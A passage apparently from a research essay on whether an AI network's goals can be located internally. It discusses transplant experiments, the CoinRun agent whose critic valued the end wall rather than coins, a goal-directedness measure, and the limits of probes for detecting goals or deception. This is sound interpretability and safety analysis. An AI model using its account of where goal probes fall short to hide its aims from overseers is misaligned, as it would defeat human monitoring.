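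Transplants don't rule out the sign flip, which describes the transplanted state as an aversion to checking for palindromes and the rest of the network as machinery that always does what it is most averse to. This description fits every transplant as well as the ordinary one does. To exclude it, an observer has to assume that the state represents something the rest of the network works to bring about, and that the network is reasonably competent at doing so. Even a program's complete source code doesn't establish these assumptions, because the program runs the same way whichever part someone labels "goal", "belief" or "planner".

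The assumption is easy to accept for a model that reliably writes the code its instructions request, but harder to apply to the CoinRun network. One part of that network chose moves, and another, the critic, estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was touching the end wall, and they did not discernibly change when a coin was visible. An observer who treated those estimates as the agent's goal would have expected it to stop at the permeable wall. After watching it go through, the observer could either call the part that chose moves irrational or conclude that the critic did not contain the goal.

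MacDermott and colleagues hope to extend their measure to utility functions that depend on a network's hidden states. Those states determine the network's output, so an unrestricted function of them could copy the whole policy, just as log p does. The extended measure would therefore still need a limit on the function's length or on the states it may use.

A system may also have no internal state that corresponds to its goal. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* gives the example of a chess program that often makes discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent can learn to expect these attacks, even though the program may find each one through a separate search and need not represent discovered attacks in general. A probe that finds no goal in a network is therefore weak evidence against a short reward function that keeps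 predicting the network's behavior in new situations.
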